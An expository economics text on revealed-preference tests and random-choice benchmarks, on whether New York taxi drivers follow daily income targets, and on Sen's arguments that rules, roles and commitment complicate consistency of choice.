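Lena's two weeks of shopping would make a very weak test, because she would pass it eight times out of nine even if she had no preferences and chose at random. Suppose she has 5 euros each week and picks a random point on her budget line, the set of baskets that use up all her money. The lines for the two weeks cross at 5/3 kilos of each food. She contradicts herself only if she buys less than 5/3 kilos of rice in the first week, when rice is cheap, and less than 5/3 kilos of beans in the second, when beans are cheap. In the first week she could buy anything from 0 to 5 kilos of rice, so the chance of her buying less than 5/3 is one in three. The same is true of beans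 in the second week, so the chance that she contradicts herself is one in nine.

Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 that economists should always make this comparison. By his measure, a test's power is the proportion of random shoppers who fail it. For Lena's two weeks, that is only one in nine. The Dutch experiment had many budget lines that crossed at different angles. When Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, all of them violated GARP, so the test's power was as high as it could be. The simulated people had an average index of 0.659, and about 5 per cent of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. Random choice can't explain the Dutch results, but many other ways of choosing still could.

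Tests with more than two goods can also be demanding. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided their money among three assets many times. Only 20 satisfied GARP exactly. Nobody's choices exactly fitted expected utility with equal chances for the three assets, which is a much narrower hypothesis than that some utility function fits.

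The test can become easier to pass as the number of goods grows, even though the shopper has more to keep track of. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) calculate what share of all the possible ways to spend a series of budgets would satisfy GARP. In their opening example, which has two budgets, the share is 82 per cent with two goods and about 95 per cent with three. They prove that if the number of purchases stays the same while the number of goods grows, the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast, as long as relative prices stay within fixed limits and continue to differ from one purchase to the next.

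Lena's case suggests why. If she split her 5 euros evenly between the two foods in the first week, she would get 2.5 kilos of rice and 1.25 of beans. At the second week's prices this basket would cost 6.25 euros, more than she has, so it could not be part of a contradiction. To contradict herself, she has to lean each week towards the food that is expensive that week and cheap in the other. With two foods, a random shopper will do that fairly often. With a hundred, her random amounts mostly even out, so her spending is very unlikely to lean far enough towards the goods that would produce a contradiction.

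The effect is large at realistic prices. Crawford and Tian matched the spread of prices in their simulations to the grocery shopping of 2,100 households in the Denver area in the 1990s. With ten purchases per shopper, more than 90 per cent of random behaviour passed once there were 9 goods, and more than 95 per cent once there were 11. With 50 purchases per shopper, the pass rate still reached 95 per cent once there were 20 goods. An economist who finds that a supermarket's customers satisfy GARP has therefore learned almost nothing about them.

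One remedy is to assume that goods fall into separate groups, so that how Lena divides her money among vegetables does not depend on how much bread she has. With 24 goods and ten purchases, practically all random behaviour passes the ordinary test. If the goods form six groups of four, no more than 7 per cent passes. But a shopper who fails this stricter test may still have consistent preferences that don't divide into those groups. For example, a cook may want more beans whenever she has more rice, while the economist has put rice and beans in different groups.

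### Becker's random shoppers

Bronars took his random shoppers from Gary Becker, who had used them in 1962 to make a different point. Becker noticed that much of what economists count as evidence of rational shopping would also appear if nobody shopped rationally, because irrational shoppers also have to stay within a budget.

Suppose that a shopper has m euros, that rice costs p euros a kilo, and that she picks a point on her budget line at random, with every point equally likely. She may buy any amount of rice from nothing up to m/p kilos, so on average she buys half of the maximum:

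average purchase = m/(2p)

Another shopper maximises √(rb), the square root of rice times beans. If beans cost q euros a kilo, buying r kilos of rice leaves her enough money for (m − pr)/q kilos of beans, so she maximises the product r(m − pr)/q. This is zero when she buys no rice or spends everything on rice, and it is symmetrical in between, so it peaks exactly halfway, at r = m/(2p). She therefore always buys at the midpoint of her budget line, which is also the average of the random shoppers' purchases.

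When rice is 2 euros a kilo, random shoppers with 12 euros each buy 3 kilos on average. Each may buy anything from 0 to 6 kilos, but the average over 10,000 of them will almost certainly fall between 2.95 and 3.05. If the price doubles, the average halves. An economist who sees only total sales will find that maximising √(rb) predicts them almost perfectly, at any prices and incomes. The shoppers' average purchases will also pass GARP, even on a set of budget lines where every shopper fails it. The economist could tell whether shoppers maximise √(rb) or choose at random by watching one person shop twice at the same prices. A maximiser would buy 3 kilos both times, while a random shopper might buy 1 kilo and then 5.

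The result also holds when the spread is uneven. Peck (2006) lets the shopper's random position on the budget line have any average. If random shoppers spend an average of 30 per cent of their money on rice, for instance, they will buy 0.3m/p kilos on average, the same amount as someone who maximises r^0.3 × b^0.7.

Becker was interested in what happens when the price of a good rises but people also get enough extra money to afford what they bought before. Economic theory implies that a rational shopper will not then buy more of that good. Suppose rice and beans both cost 2 euros a kilo, so that random shoppers with 12 euros buy 3 kilos of each on average. If rice goes up to 4 euros, they need 18 euros to afford that average basket. With 18 euros they buy 18/8 = 2.25 kilos of rice on average, which is less than before, even though none of them considered the price. The reason, which *Choice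 at Finite Capacity* (2026) restates in general terms, is that the new budget line pivots around the old average basket, leaving fewer baskets with a lot of the more expensive good and more baskets with little of it.

Peck (2004) explains that Becker also considered a second kind of irrationality, inertia, in which people try to buy what they bought last time whatever the prices. In the example just given, the 18-euro budget now buys at most 4.5 kilos of rice. People who used to buy 5 or 6 kilos have to buy less, and the rest have no reason to buy more, so average purchases of rice fall again.

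In a passage from his 1962 paper, quoted on the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, Becker concludes that households behave as if they were rational and equally as if they were irrational, because the main evidence for the first claim supports the second just as well. The evidence he meant is that people buy less of a good when its price rises. The same doubt applies to some results on animals. In experiments that Harbaugh and colleagues describe, rats and pigeons "bought" food by pressing levers, with a limited number of presses as their income. When one food required more presses and the animals got extra presses to make up for it, 87 per cent of the rats and 81 per cent of the pigeons ate less of that food. A rat that pressed the levers at random over two weeks would probably also have eaten less of it.

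*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* reports that some economists have used Becker's model to support as-if arguments, while others have used it to test whether rational choice theory is true. Both uses make sense. If the budget alone makes demand slope downwards, a theory that assumes maximisation can safely predict that slope, but the slope is very poor evidence that anyone is maximising.

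### Traders who bid at random

Becker's argument covers how much people buy at a given price, but prices come from people trading with one another. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that made random bids and offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. Gode and Sunder measured its efficiency, which is the total gain from its trades as a percentage of the largest total gain possible. Forbidding the programs to buy for more than the goods were worth to them, or to sell for less than the goods cost them, was enough to bring efficiency close to 100 per cent.

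A small market shows how this can happen. Suppose one buyer values a good at 10 euros and another at 6, while one seller has a cost of 3 euros and another a cost of 8. The total gain is largest, at 7 euros, when the first buyer trades with the first seller and the other two don't trade. If the first buyer trades with the second seller instead, they gain only 2 euros, but the remaining buyer and seller can then trade for a gain of 3. The total is 5 euros, or 71 per cent of the maximum, which is the worst possible outcome if trading continues until no permitted trade is left. The better outcome is also more likely, because the first buyer can bid up to 10 euros and the first seller can accept as little as 3, which gives them the widest range of prices on which to agree.

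Gode and Sunder conclude that the efficiency of such auctions comes largely from their structure, not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. Friedman had argued that firms look like maximisers because the market drives out those that don't make money. In these simulations no program went bankrupt and none improved with experience, so the efficiency did not depend on the market selecting better traders. But the result concerns the total gain, and a trader who bids at random can still get a bad price.

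### What the fitted function can do

A function like √(rb) is good for forecasting how much of a product a whole market will buy when prices or incomes change. It keeps working as long as the average share of spending on each product stays the same, whether people maximise, choose at random or do some of each. If a shop moves the rice next to the entrance and careless shoppers start to pick up more of it, the forecast will be wrong. An economist can fit a new function to the new sales and say that tastes have changed, but could not have predicted the change from the old function.

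Economists also use revealed preference to put limits on how much a price change helps or harms someone. The consistent Lena had 4 euros and bought (2, 1) when rice cost 1 euro and beans cost 2. If the two prices are swapped, 5 euros is enough to keep her as well off as before, because it buys her old basket. Less than 2 euros is not enough, because anything she could buy with it at the new prices would have cost less than 4 euros at the old ones, so she could have bought it then and had money left over. The amount she needs is therefore between 2 and 5 euros. If she still has 4 euros, the change has harmed her by the equivalent of at most 1 euro, and may have helped her by as much as 2.

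We can calculate these limits without picking one utility function, and Lena's later purchase of (1, 2) does not narrow them. But the calculation assumes that her tastes stayed the same, that she would always rather have more food, and that she chooses what is good for her. The two purchases can't confirm any of these assumptions. If Lena chose at random and happened to buy these baskets, we would get the same limits but learn nothing from them about her welfare.

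A perfect score in a powerful test also does not show how someone chooses. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may pass because they handle a complicated problem with a simple rule, in which case the preferences their choices "reveal" may not be their real ones. For example, a participant who always put the same number of points into both accounts would score 1, and so would an extremely risk-averse participant who weighed up every option on every budget line. High scores also occur in quite different settings, including experiments on sharing money with another person and tests of language models.

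Suppose, finally, that Lena has a rule of spending half her money on rice and half on beans. On every budget, she will buy exactly what a maximiser of √(rb) would buy, so no record of prices and purchases could tell the two apart. A choice between two gift hampers might, if the first held 3 kilos of each food and the second held 1 kilo of rice and 8 of beans. The maximiser would take the first, because √9 is greater than √8. Lena's rule covers only how to divide money, so she would have to choose between the hampers in some other way.

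## New York taxi drivers: a daily target or a trade-off between money and time

Taxi drivers' records are a better test than Lena's receipts of whether someone follows a rule or makes a trade-off. Some economists think drivers go home once they have made a certain amount of money, and others think they weigh money against time. These views predict opposite responses to a day of good pay. New York drivers are also unusually free to choose their hours. A driver without his own cab typically leases one for a 12-hour shift at a fixed fee, pays for the fuel, keeps all the fares and can stop whenever he likes.

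### A target and a trade-off

Suppose a driver can make $20 an hour on Monday and $25 an hour on Tuesday. Omar has a goal of $200 a day in mind, so he works 10 hours on Monday and 8 on Tuesday. Nina has no target, but she gets more tired as the day goes on. After h hours of driving, she will continue only if driving pays more than $2.50 × h an hour, so she stops after 8 hours on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. Her choices maximise the utility function Y − 1.25h², where Y is the day's income. Each drives 18 hours in total, but Omar makes $400 and Nina makes $410, because she works longer on the day that pays better.

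Economists compare such responses by their elasticity, roughly the percentage change in hours when hourly pay rises by 1 per cent. Omar works 200/W hours when pay is W dollars an hour, so his elasticity is −1. Nina's is +1. Other drivers who trade off money and time as she does could have a larger or smaller elasticity, but it should be positive, since one good day hardly changes how rich they are.

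This prediction assumes that good pay lasts through the day. As Crawford and Meng point out in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (2011), if a good morning doesn't predict a good afternoon, a driver like Nina has no reason to stay out longer, and her elasticity will be close to zero. So only a clearly negative elasticity is evidence against the trade-off.

### What the trip sheets showed

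In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler used the sheets on which drivers recorded the time and fare of each trip. Their three samples covered 70 shifts by 13 drivers, 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers, and 712 shifts by 712 drivers, according to Henry Farber's *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014). Camerer and his colleagues divided each shift's income by its length to get hourly pay, then estimated how hours varied with pay, allowing for factors such as the weather and the day of the week. The elasticities ranged from −0.19 to −0.62, meaning that drivers tended to work fewer hours when hourly pay was higher. They concluded that the drivers' behaviour was consistent with daily income targets.

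Calculating hourly pay this way can produce a negative elasticity purely from errors in the recorded hours. Suppose Nina takes $200 in 8 hours on each of two days, but one of her sheets wrongly shows 10 hours. The record will then contain a 10-hour day at $20 an hour and an 8-hour day at $25, exactly like Omar's.

Camerer and his colleagues knew about this problem, so they predicted each driver's hourly pay from what other drivers earned on the same day, which a mistake on Nina's sheet would not affect. The elasticities in the two larger samples became even more negative, between −0.93 and −1.31. In the smallest sample the elasticity was close to zero.

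But this method can't deal with events that affect every driver at once, an objection that Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, credit to Farber (2005). For instance, if a big match on television sends many drivers home early, the remaining drivers will find passengers faster. Pay will be high on a day of short shifts, even if nobody has a target. A researcher can't distinguish this from Omar's behaviour using the trip sheets.

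### When drivers stop

In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber estimated the chance that a driver would stop for the day after each trip, rather than using average pay. Omar's chance of stopping should depend on the money he has taken so far, and Nina's on the hours she has worked. According to Thakral and Tô, Farber's estimates imply that after 8.5 hours an extra $100 raised the chance of stopping by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 15 per cent. The standard error was 1.5 points, so he couldn't tell a modest effect of income from none.

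New York later required every cab to record its trips electronically. Farber's 2014 paper used records from 8,802 randomly chosen drivers, covering more than 5 million shifts between 2009 and 2013. When he calculated hourly pay by dividing income by hours and allowed for differences between drivers, the elasticity was −0.10. When he instead predicted hourly pay from other drivers' average earnings that day, it was +0.59. The elasticity was higher on night shifts than on day shifts, plausibly because day drivers often have to hand over the cab at a set time. In the 2015 published version, Farber added that the chance of stopping rose strongly with hours worked but was at best weakly related to income.

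Farber also tested the popular explanation that cabs are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their targets early and go home. When it rained, cabs spent 4.8 per cent more time with passengers but covered 2.4 per cent fewer miles with them, and drivers earned no more per hour. There were still about 7 per cent fewer cabs on the street. Since drivers could not have been reaching their targets sooner, Farber suggests that some of them dislike driving in the rain.

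Experience made drivers behave more like Nina. Among new drivers, the elasticity rose from about 0.3 in the second week to about 0.7 in the third year. Some of those who responded least to pay soon quit, which fits Friedman's selection argument. But the elasticity also rose among drivers who stayed, so most of the change seems to come from learning.

### Writing the target into the utility function

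These results count against a strict target, but economists can also treat a target as part of what a driver wants, using a reference-dependent utility function in which the target is prospect theory's reference point. Farber sets out a version for taxi drivers, drawing on work by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Falling short of the target by some amount lowers the driver's utility more than exceeding it by the same amount raises it.

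Suppose that a dollar counts twice as much below $200 as above it, and that tiredness has the same cost as it does for Nina. One such function is

U = (4/3)(Y − 200) − 1.25h² when Y is below 200

U = (2/3)(Y − 200) − 1.25h² when Y is 200 or more

The table compares the hours this function predicts with Omar's and Nina's.

| Hourly pay | Omar: strict $200 target | Nina: no target | Reference point of $200 |
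|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 13.3 | 6 | 8 |
| $20 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| $25 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| $30 | 6.7 | 12 | 8 |

A driver with this function behaves like Omar only when pay is between about $19 and $27 an hour. At $15 he gets too tired to reach his target and stops with $120. At $30 he passes the target and keeps working until he has earned $240. The function therefore specifies where the target should matter, as Friedman asked of a hypothesis.

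Farber checked that range against his data. He assumed that losses count one and a half times as much as gains, which is at the low end of most estimates, and that the elasticity would be 0.5 without a target. Under these assumptions, drivers should act like Omar whenever the day's pay is between about 14 per cent below and 13 per cent above what they expected. This was true on about 98 per cent of days. Yet even on the half of days when pay was closest to his estimate of what drivers expected, the elasticity was +0.38.

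That result depends on what the target is. If economists can choose it after they have seen the shift, the function can fit almost anything. For example, if a driver with the function above earned $20 an hour and stopped at any point between 5.3 and 10.7 hours, we could explain it by setting his target at whatever he had just earned. That explanation would be circular, because we would have inferred the target from when he stopped.

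In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), Farber estimated drivers' targets from their stopping decisions. He found that drivers might have a target on a given day, but that it varied a lot from day to day and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. Such a target is little help in predicting when a driver will stop the next day.

Crawford and Meng reanalysed Farber's data using income targets based on what each driver could expect to earn, measured by his average income on the same weekday, excluding the shift being explained. This makes the theory testable, because the target can no longer be adjusted to match wherever the driver happened to stop. They also gave each driver a target for hours, and found that the two targets could account for both Camerer's negative elasticities and Farber's finding that hours matter more than income.

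However, the hours target makes the theory harder to test. A driver who usually works nine hours may stop then because they have arranged to be home for dinner, or because working longer than expected feels like a loss. The trip records do not include drivers' evening plans, so stopping times alone cannot separate these explanations.

### A target that moves

Thakral and Tô used the 2013 records of more than 37,000 drivers to test whether a driver's decision to stop depends on when in the shift he earned his money. For Omar it shouldn't, because a dollar from the morning brings him as close to $200 as a dollar from the last trip. After 8.5 hours of work, a driver's usual chance of stopping was 13.2 in 100. Having earned 10 per cent more that day (about $26) raised that chance by about 3 per cent of its usual level. If the extra $26 came in the eighth hour, the chance rose by 10 per cent,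 to about 14.5 in 100. If it came in the first four hours, it made little or no difference.

They explain this with a target that catches up with the driver's earnings. After each trip, the new target is

θ × (old target) + (1 − θ) × (income the driver now expects for the day)

The target stays fixed all day if θ is 1 and adjusts at once if θ is 0, in which case the driver behaves like Nina. The estimated θ is 0.84 per trip, so the target absorbs about 40 per cent of a surprise in earnings within an hour and 90 per cent within four. Suppose a driver who expected to make $260 gets an unexpected $26. An hour later his target has risen by about $10, so he is still about $16 ahead of it. After four hours he is less than $3 ahead, and the windfall gives him hardly any reason to stop.

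The model does more than redescribe when drivers stop, because the day's first target comes from the driver's other shifts and one value of θ has to work for everyone. The model also reproduced the gradual fading of the effect. Thakral and Tô did not choose θ specifically to match that fading, but they estimated it from the same stopping decisions, so the match is not a hold-out test. A moving target also makes the theory harder to refute. They point out that workers might have targets even if a surprise morning payment did not change their hours, because the targets could have adjusted by the afternoon.

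### Could drivers without targets produce the same records?

Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, argue that drivers' behavior can be explained without a daily target. In their model, a driver compares what he can expect to earn by continuing with the value he places on his time. This is Nina's trade-off, except that the driver looks ahead and knows that pay will change during the day.

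The first explanation Buchholz and colleagues give is that drivers rest more as a shift goes on. They infer this because waits between passengers get longer while drivers don't search much farther afield. A long shift therefore tends to have low average pay even if pay has no effect on how long the driver works. When they applied Camerer's method to data from 2012, they got an elasticity of −0.68. Leaving out the part of any wait beyond 30 minutes changed it to −0.37, and leaving out the part beyond 10 minutes changed it to +0.05. The 10-minute cutoff may remove too much, since a driver who waits for 15 minutes may still be looking for a passenger, and cutting that time would make shifts on slow days look shorter than they were. The sign of the result still depends on what counts as work, which is worrying.

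Buchholz and colleagues also simulated drivers who had no targets, analysed the simulated shifts using Camerer's method, and got an elasticity of −0.60. A negative elasticity from this method is poor evidence of a target, since drivers without one can produce it too.

Their second explanation is that a driver who goes home after a lucrative late trip may be reacting to where it took him. A trip from Manhattan to Queens pays about $11 an hour more than a trip within Manhattan, but the driver's next stretch of work pays about $10 an hour less because passengers are scarcer in Queens.

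Thakral and Tô had allowed for the neighbourhood where each trip ended, which reduced the effect of an extra 10 per cent earned in the eighth hour from 16 to 10 per cent. Location therefore accounts for some of the effect but apparently not all of it. The simulated drivers also match the real ones only roughly, since their chance of stopping rose clearly with income from the seventh hour but not with income from the eighth. The New York records rule out a strict daily target for most drivers, but a driver with a slowly moving target is still hard to tell apart from one who looks ahead.

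### Asking drivers what they need

The New York studies all had to infer the target. Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, asked 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya how much cash they needed each day, and found that many treated that amount as their target for the day. Dupas and Robinson suggest that the target is a personal rule. Cycling with passengers is exhausting, and someone who has promised himself to earn enough for the day's needs is less likely to give up early.

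*The Daily Grind* reports from Kenyan drivers' logbooks that the chance of a driver quitting jumped once he had earned the cash he needed that day. But giving randomly chosen drivers cash had no effect on how much they worked. A driver who only wanted to have enough money by evening should have gone home sooner after receiving cash, so these drivers seem to have had a goal of earning the money.

This is much stronger evidence of an internalised goal than a negative elasticity, because the researchers knew the target without inferring it from the stopping times. It doesn't follow that New York drivers have similar goals. Even people who have targets may not aim for money. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) found that drivers with a target for hours became more likely to stop once they reached it, while the effects of earnings targets were not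 statistically significant.

### When the fare changes

City officials considering a fare increase need to know how drivers will respond, but past hours and pay may be a poor guide. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data depend partly on people's expectations, which a new policy changes. A model that fits behaviour under the old policy may therefore fail under the new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

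Reference points that follow expectations are a good example. Suppose a driver has the function with the kink, but her target is the income she expects from a normal day. At $20 an hour she expects to work 8 hours, as Nina would, so her target is $160. If higher fares raise her pay to $24 an hour, she will at first reach $160 and stop after 6 hours and 40 minutes. Once she is used to the new pay, she will expect to work 9.6 hours, as Nina would at $24 an hour, and her target will rise to about $230. An economist who had studied only her response to unexpectedly good days would predict that higher fares would shorten her shifts by a sixth, but in the long run they would lengthen them by a fifth.

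If her target were instead the $160 she needs for rent and food, it would not rise with the fare, and the economist's prediction would be right. Both targets can fit the old records equally well, so the economist needs to know what sets the target to make a reliable forecast.

A model based on Nina's trade-off can fail too. A permanent rise in fares makes drivers richer over their whole lives, and they may take some of the gain as free time. Farber cites a study by Ashenfelter, Doran and Schaller, who found an elasticity of −0.2 after the permanent fare rises of 1996 and 2004. The same drivers could still work longer on an unusually good day.

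Buchholz and colleagues estimate that if a single driver's earnings from each trip rose by 18 per cent, he would add 67 minutes to a typical shift of about seven and a half hours. But if everyone's fares rise, passengers take fewer cab trips and more drivers compete for them, so each driver waits longer between trips. Using records from before and after the 2012 fare rise, the researchers estimate that the elasticity of shift length with respect to fares is about 0.12 for the whole market. At that rate, an 18 per cent rise in fares would add only about 10 minutes to the shift.

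New York's taxi regulator raised fares by 23 per cent in January 2023 and predicted that drivers' earnings would rise by 33 per cent. Buchholz and colleagues calculate that such a rise in earnings would require a market-wide elasticity above 0.40, and conclude that drivers will gain much less than the regulator expected.

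## The guest who leaves the last apple: choices governed by rules and roles

A taxi driver's target concerns only his own money and hours, so economists can write it into his utility function once they know it. Good manners are harder to include, because whether an act is polite depends on the situation. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used the example of a dinner guest to show that someone can behave sensibly and still fail the standard tests of consistency.

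### One apple or two

Suppose Ruth is the guest. When the fruit basket reaches her, it holds one apple. She would like it, but she takes nothing because taking the last one would be rude. On another evening the basket holds two apples, and she takes one.

| What Ruth can have | What she takes |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or apple A | Nothing |
| Nothing, apple A, or apple B | Apple A |

These choices violate the contraction condition, which requires that if someone chooses an option from a larger menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Similarly, the tallest person in a country must also be the tallest person in her own town. Ruth takes apple A from the menu of three, so the condition requires her to take it when apple B is gone. Unless she is indifferent between apple A and taking nothing, no utility function over these three options can fit both choices, because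 taking nothing would need a higher number than apple A on the first evening and a lower one on the second.

Economists could say how much money Lena had wasted when her purchases of rice and beans contradicted each other, but Ruth hasn't wasted anything. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

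A mistake can also produce the same pattern as Ruth's choices. A shopper might buy nothing when a shop stocks one expensive jam, but buy that jam when the shop adds an even more expensive one, because the first now looks like a bargain. We could tell him apart from Ruth by changing something other than the menu. If the host mentions that everyone else has had enough fruit, Ruth may well take the last apple, but hearing that other customers have all the jam they need shouldn't affect the shopper.

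A menu can also affect a choice by giving the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain that an ordinary ranking can account for this if we distinguish what he picks from what he gets. Suppose he gives tea in a drug-free house a utility of 10, staying at home 6, and tea in a house where people take cocaine 2. If he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the house is drug-free, going to tea has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so he goes. The offer of cocaine removes his doubt and lowers that figure to 2, so he stays at home. If he had already known about the cocaine, he would have stayed at home whatever was on offer. Ruth's case is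 different because she learns nothing about the apples from there being a second one.

People may also refuse an option to protest against a restricted menu. Bossert and Suzumura describe an example from Sen in which a government bans every newspaper except its own. Someone who would have picked the government's paper from a full news-stand may refuse to buy it when it is the only one left.

### Who chooses, and for whom

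In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argues that people may care about the act of choosing as well as what they end up with. He imagines a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush to it herself. She would sit in the same chair either way, so a ranking of chairs can't explain her behaviour.

A person's position can affect her choice even when the menu stays the same. Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* discusses an example in which people take turns picking from a basket of apples and one mango. Someone who likes mangoes best may take the mango if she picks last, but an apple if another person is still waiting. An observer who ignored the order of picking would conclude both that she prefers mangoes to apples and that she prefers apples to mangoes.

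Responsibility for someone else can have a similar effect. Suppose Ruth puts €10,000 of her own savings into shares, but buys government bonds with the €10,000 she manages as her nephew's trustee. An observer who had seen only her own account would predict the wrong investment for the trust, and one who fitted a single utility function to both accounts might wrongly conclude that she was moderately cautious in each. Ruth may choose bonds for the trust even if her nephew loves risk, because she thinks a trustee shouldn't gamble with his money.

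Sen also points out in his 1997 paper that people often have to choose before they have finished weighing the options. He distinguishes an option that is at least as good as every alternative from one that is merely maximal, meaning that no alternative is better. Suppose Ruth has a job offer in Oslo, where the pay is higher, and another in Lyon, where her mother lives, and can't decide how they compare. She judges neither job to be at least as good as the other, so both are maximal, and when the deadline comes she takes the one in Oslo. An observer who records that she prefers Oslo attributes to her a judgement she never made. We can't simply call her indifferent either, because then an extra €10 a month would have been enough to make her choose Lyon, and it probably wouldn't have been.

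### A rule that comes before the ranking

Sen also allows for constraints that people impose on themselves. In a passage that Bossert and Suzumura quote, he writes that a person "may first restrict the choice options" to a permissible set and then look for the maximal options within it. If S is the menu, K(S) is the set of options on it that she permits herself, and R is her ranking, then she chooses from M(K(S), R), the maximal options in K(S).

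Ruth's ranking R is the same on both evenings and puts either apple above "nothing". When the basket holds one apple, K(S) contains only "nothing", so she takes nothing. When it holds two, K(S) is the whole menu, so she takes an apple.

A theorist can get the same choices without a rule by assigning a utility of 2 to taking an apple and 1 to taking nothing, with a penalty of 3 for taking the last apple. Taking the last apple then has a utility of −1, which is less than the 1 for taking nothing, so this Ruth leaves it too. Sen accepts that an "as if" preference of this kind works formally, but he thinks understanding the social behaviour takes more than formal equivalence.

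The two accounts can predict different choices when Ruth wants the apple more. Suppose that she has eaten nothing all day, so that an apple is now worth 5 to her. With the penalty, the last apple scores 2, and she should take it. If she is following a rule that she won't break out of hunger, she will still leave it. The theorist could then raise the penalty to 10, but only after seeing what she did. People break many real rules of etiquette when they are hungry enough, and for those rules the penalty may be the better model.

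The as-if preference also doesn't show what Ruth wants. If she is following a rule about what she may take, she'll be pleased when her host puts the last apple on her plate, just like the guest with the chair. If we knew only that she ranks "nothing" above "the last apple", we might expect her to be annoyed. We can't tell from the penalty of 3 when it will stop applying, so to predict what she will do when the others have gone home, we need to know what the rule is for.

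### Acting on goals that are not one's own

Sen had raised a related problem in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, also with apples. Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this is unfair, but admits that he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he has the small apple.

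The answer depends on why the first boy would have taken the small apple. If he would have enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large one, he has lost nothing. Sen calls this sympathy, in which other people's welfare affects one's own. If he wanted the large one but would have taken the small one because he thought it right, he has a reason to be cross. Sen calls this second motive commitment. He would have taken the small apple either way, so a record of his choices would not show which motive he had.

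Sen later separated three assumptions that economists tend to treat as one when they describe people as self-interested. The definitions in the table follow those quoted in *Identity and Commitment* (Davis 2004).

| Assumption | What it means | Someone who doesn't fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | A person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and the richness of her own life | A father who is happier when his daughter eats well |
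| Self-welfare goal | Her only goal is to maximise her own welfare | A volunteer who relieves misery that causes her no distress |
| Self-goal choice | She bases her choices entirely on the pursuit of her own goals | A guest who makes room for other people's goals without adopting them |

Economists can drop the first two assumptions and still hold that people maximise something. The father's utility function can include his daughter's meals, and the volunteer's can include the end of the misery. Self-goal choice is much harder to drop. Yet Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people can reasonably follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even unselfish ones, because they live among others who have goals too.

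Cudd identifies the prisoner's dilemma as Sen's main example. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. Whatever the other player does, each gains 1 by not cooperating, so two players who pursue their own goals end up with 1 each. Now suppose each acts as if she liked mutual cooperation best and wanted to cooperate whenever the other did. If each trusts the other to do this, both cooperate and get 3, which is better even by their original goals.

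"As if" has an unusual meaning here, because Sen's players themselves decide to act on a ranking that isn't theirs, whereas an onlooker describes Friedman's billiard player as if he knew the formulas. Sen's essay allows for such a decision by letting people rank preference rankings, so that someone can judge it better to have, or to act on, preferences other than her own. He thought economists had lost sight of such judgements by giving each person "one all-purpose preference ordering".

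Cudd thinks the higher payoff explains why it is rational to act on borrowed preferences. It does explain why two people would be glad to be committed, but not why a player who is sure of the other's cooperation should turn down the payoff of 4. Doing so requires some other reason, such as loyalty or a promise.

In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), the philosopher Philip Pettit objects to the idea that people can set their own goals aside. On the usual view of action, a person does something because she wants some result and believes that this will bring it about. If Ruth leaves the apple so that another guest can have it, then the other guest's having it has become one of her goals, and she is still acting on her own goals. Pettit suspects that Sen's idea of a goal is too narrow, as though every goal had to come from a person's standing system of goals. What Sen calls commitment could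 then be the formation of a new goal, perhaps for a single occasion, that gives priority to another person's good.

One reply is that some goals don't belong to anyone individually. Hans Bernhard Schmid (2005), in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice*, agrees that simply taking over other people's goals would be a paradoxical way of eliminating oneself. But Schmid (2009) argues that Sen's claim makes sense when people act together. When two friends carry a sofa upstairs, their goal is to get it there together. If one stops to rest, the other waits, even though he isn't tired. What he does if his friend gives up and goes home might show whether he also has a goal of his own. Someone who personally wants the sofa upstairs will look for another helper, while someone who was only taking part in a joint effort may leave it in the hall.

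Pauer-Studer (2006), in *Identity, Commitment, and Morality*, defends Sen by distinguishing a person's social identity from a more basic capacity to reflect on her reasons. People often replace their goals and remain the same people, as when a failed novelist decides to become a musician. On this view, Ruth can take on the concerns of a group she belongs to without losing herself, because she can still ask whether those concerns are worth having.

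Cudd herself replies that many commitments are tacit. People absorb the norms of their community and follow them without having them in mind, which she thinks still counts as agency. She imagines two explanations of why a student called Anil picks a mango. He may want to impress his girlfriend with his commitment to cooking authentic Indian food for a fundraising dinner, or he may just be in the habit of cooking the food of his homeland. If his girlfriend announces that she can't stand mangoes, Anil has a reason to pick something else if he wanted to impress her, but he will probably still pick the mango if he was following a habit. This test distinguishes the two explanations whether or not we describe his habit as one of his goals.

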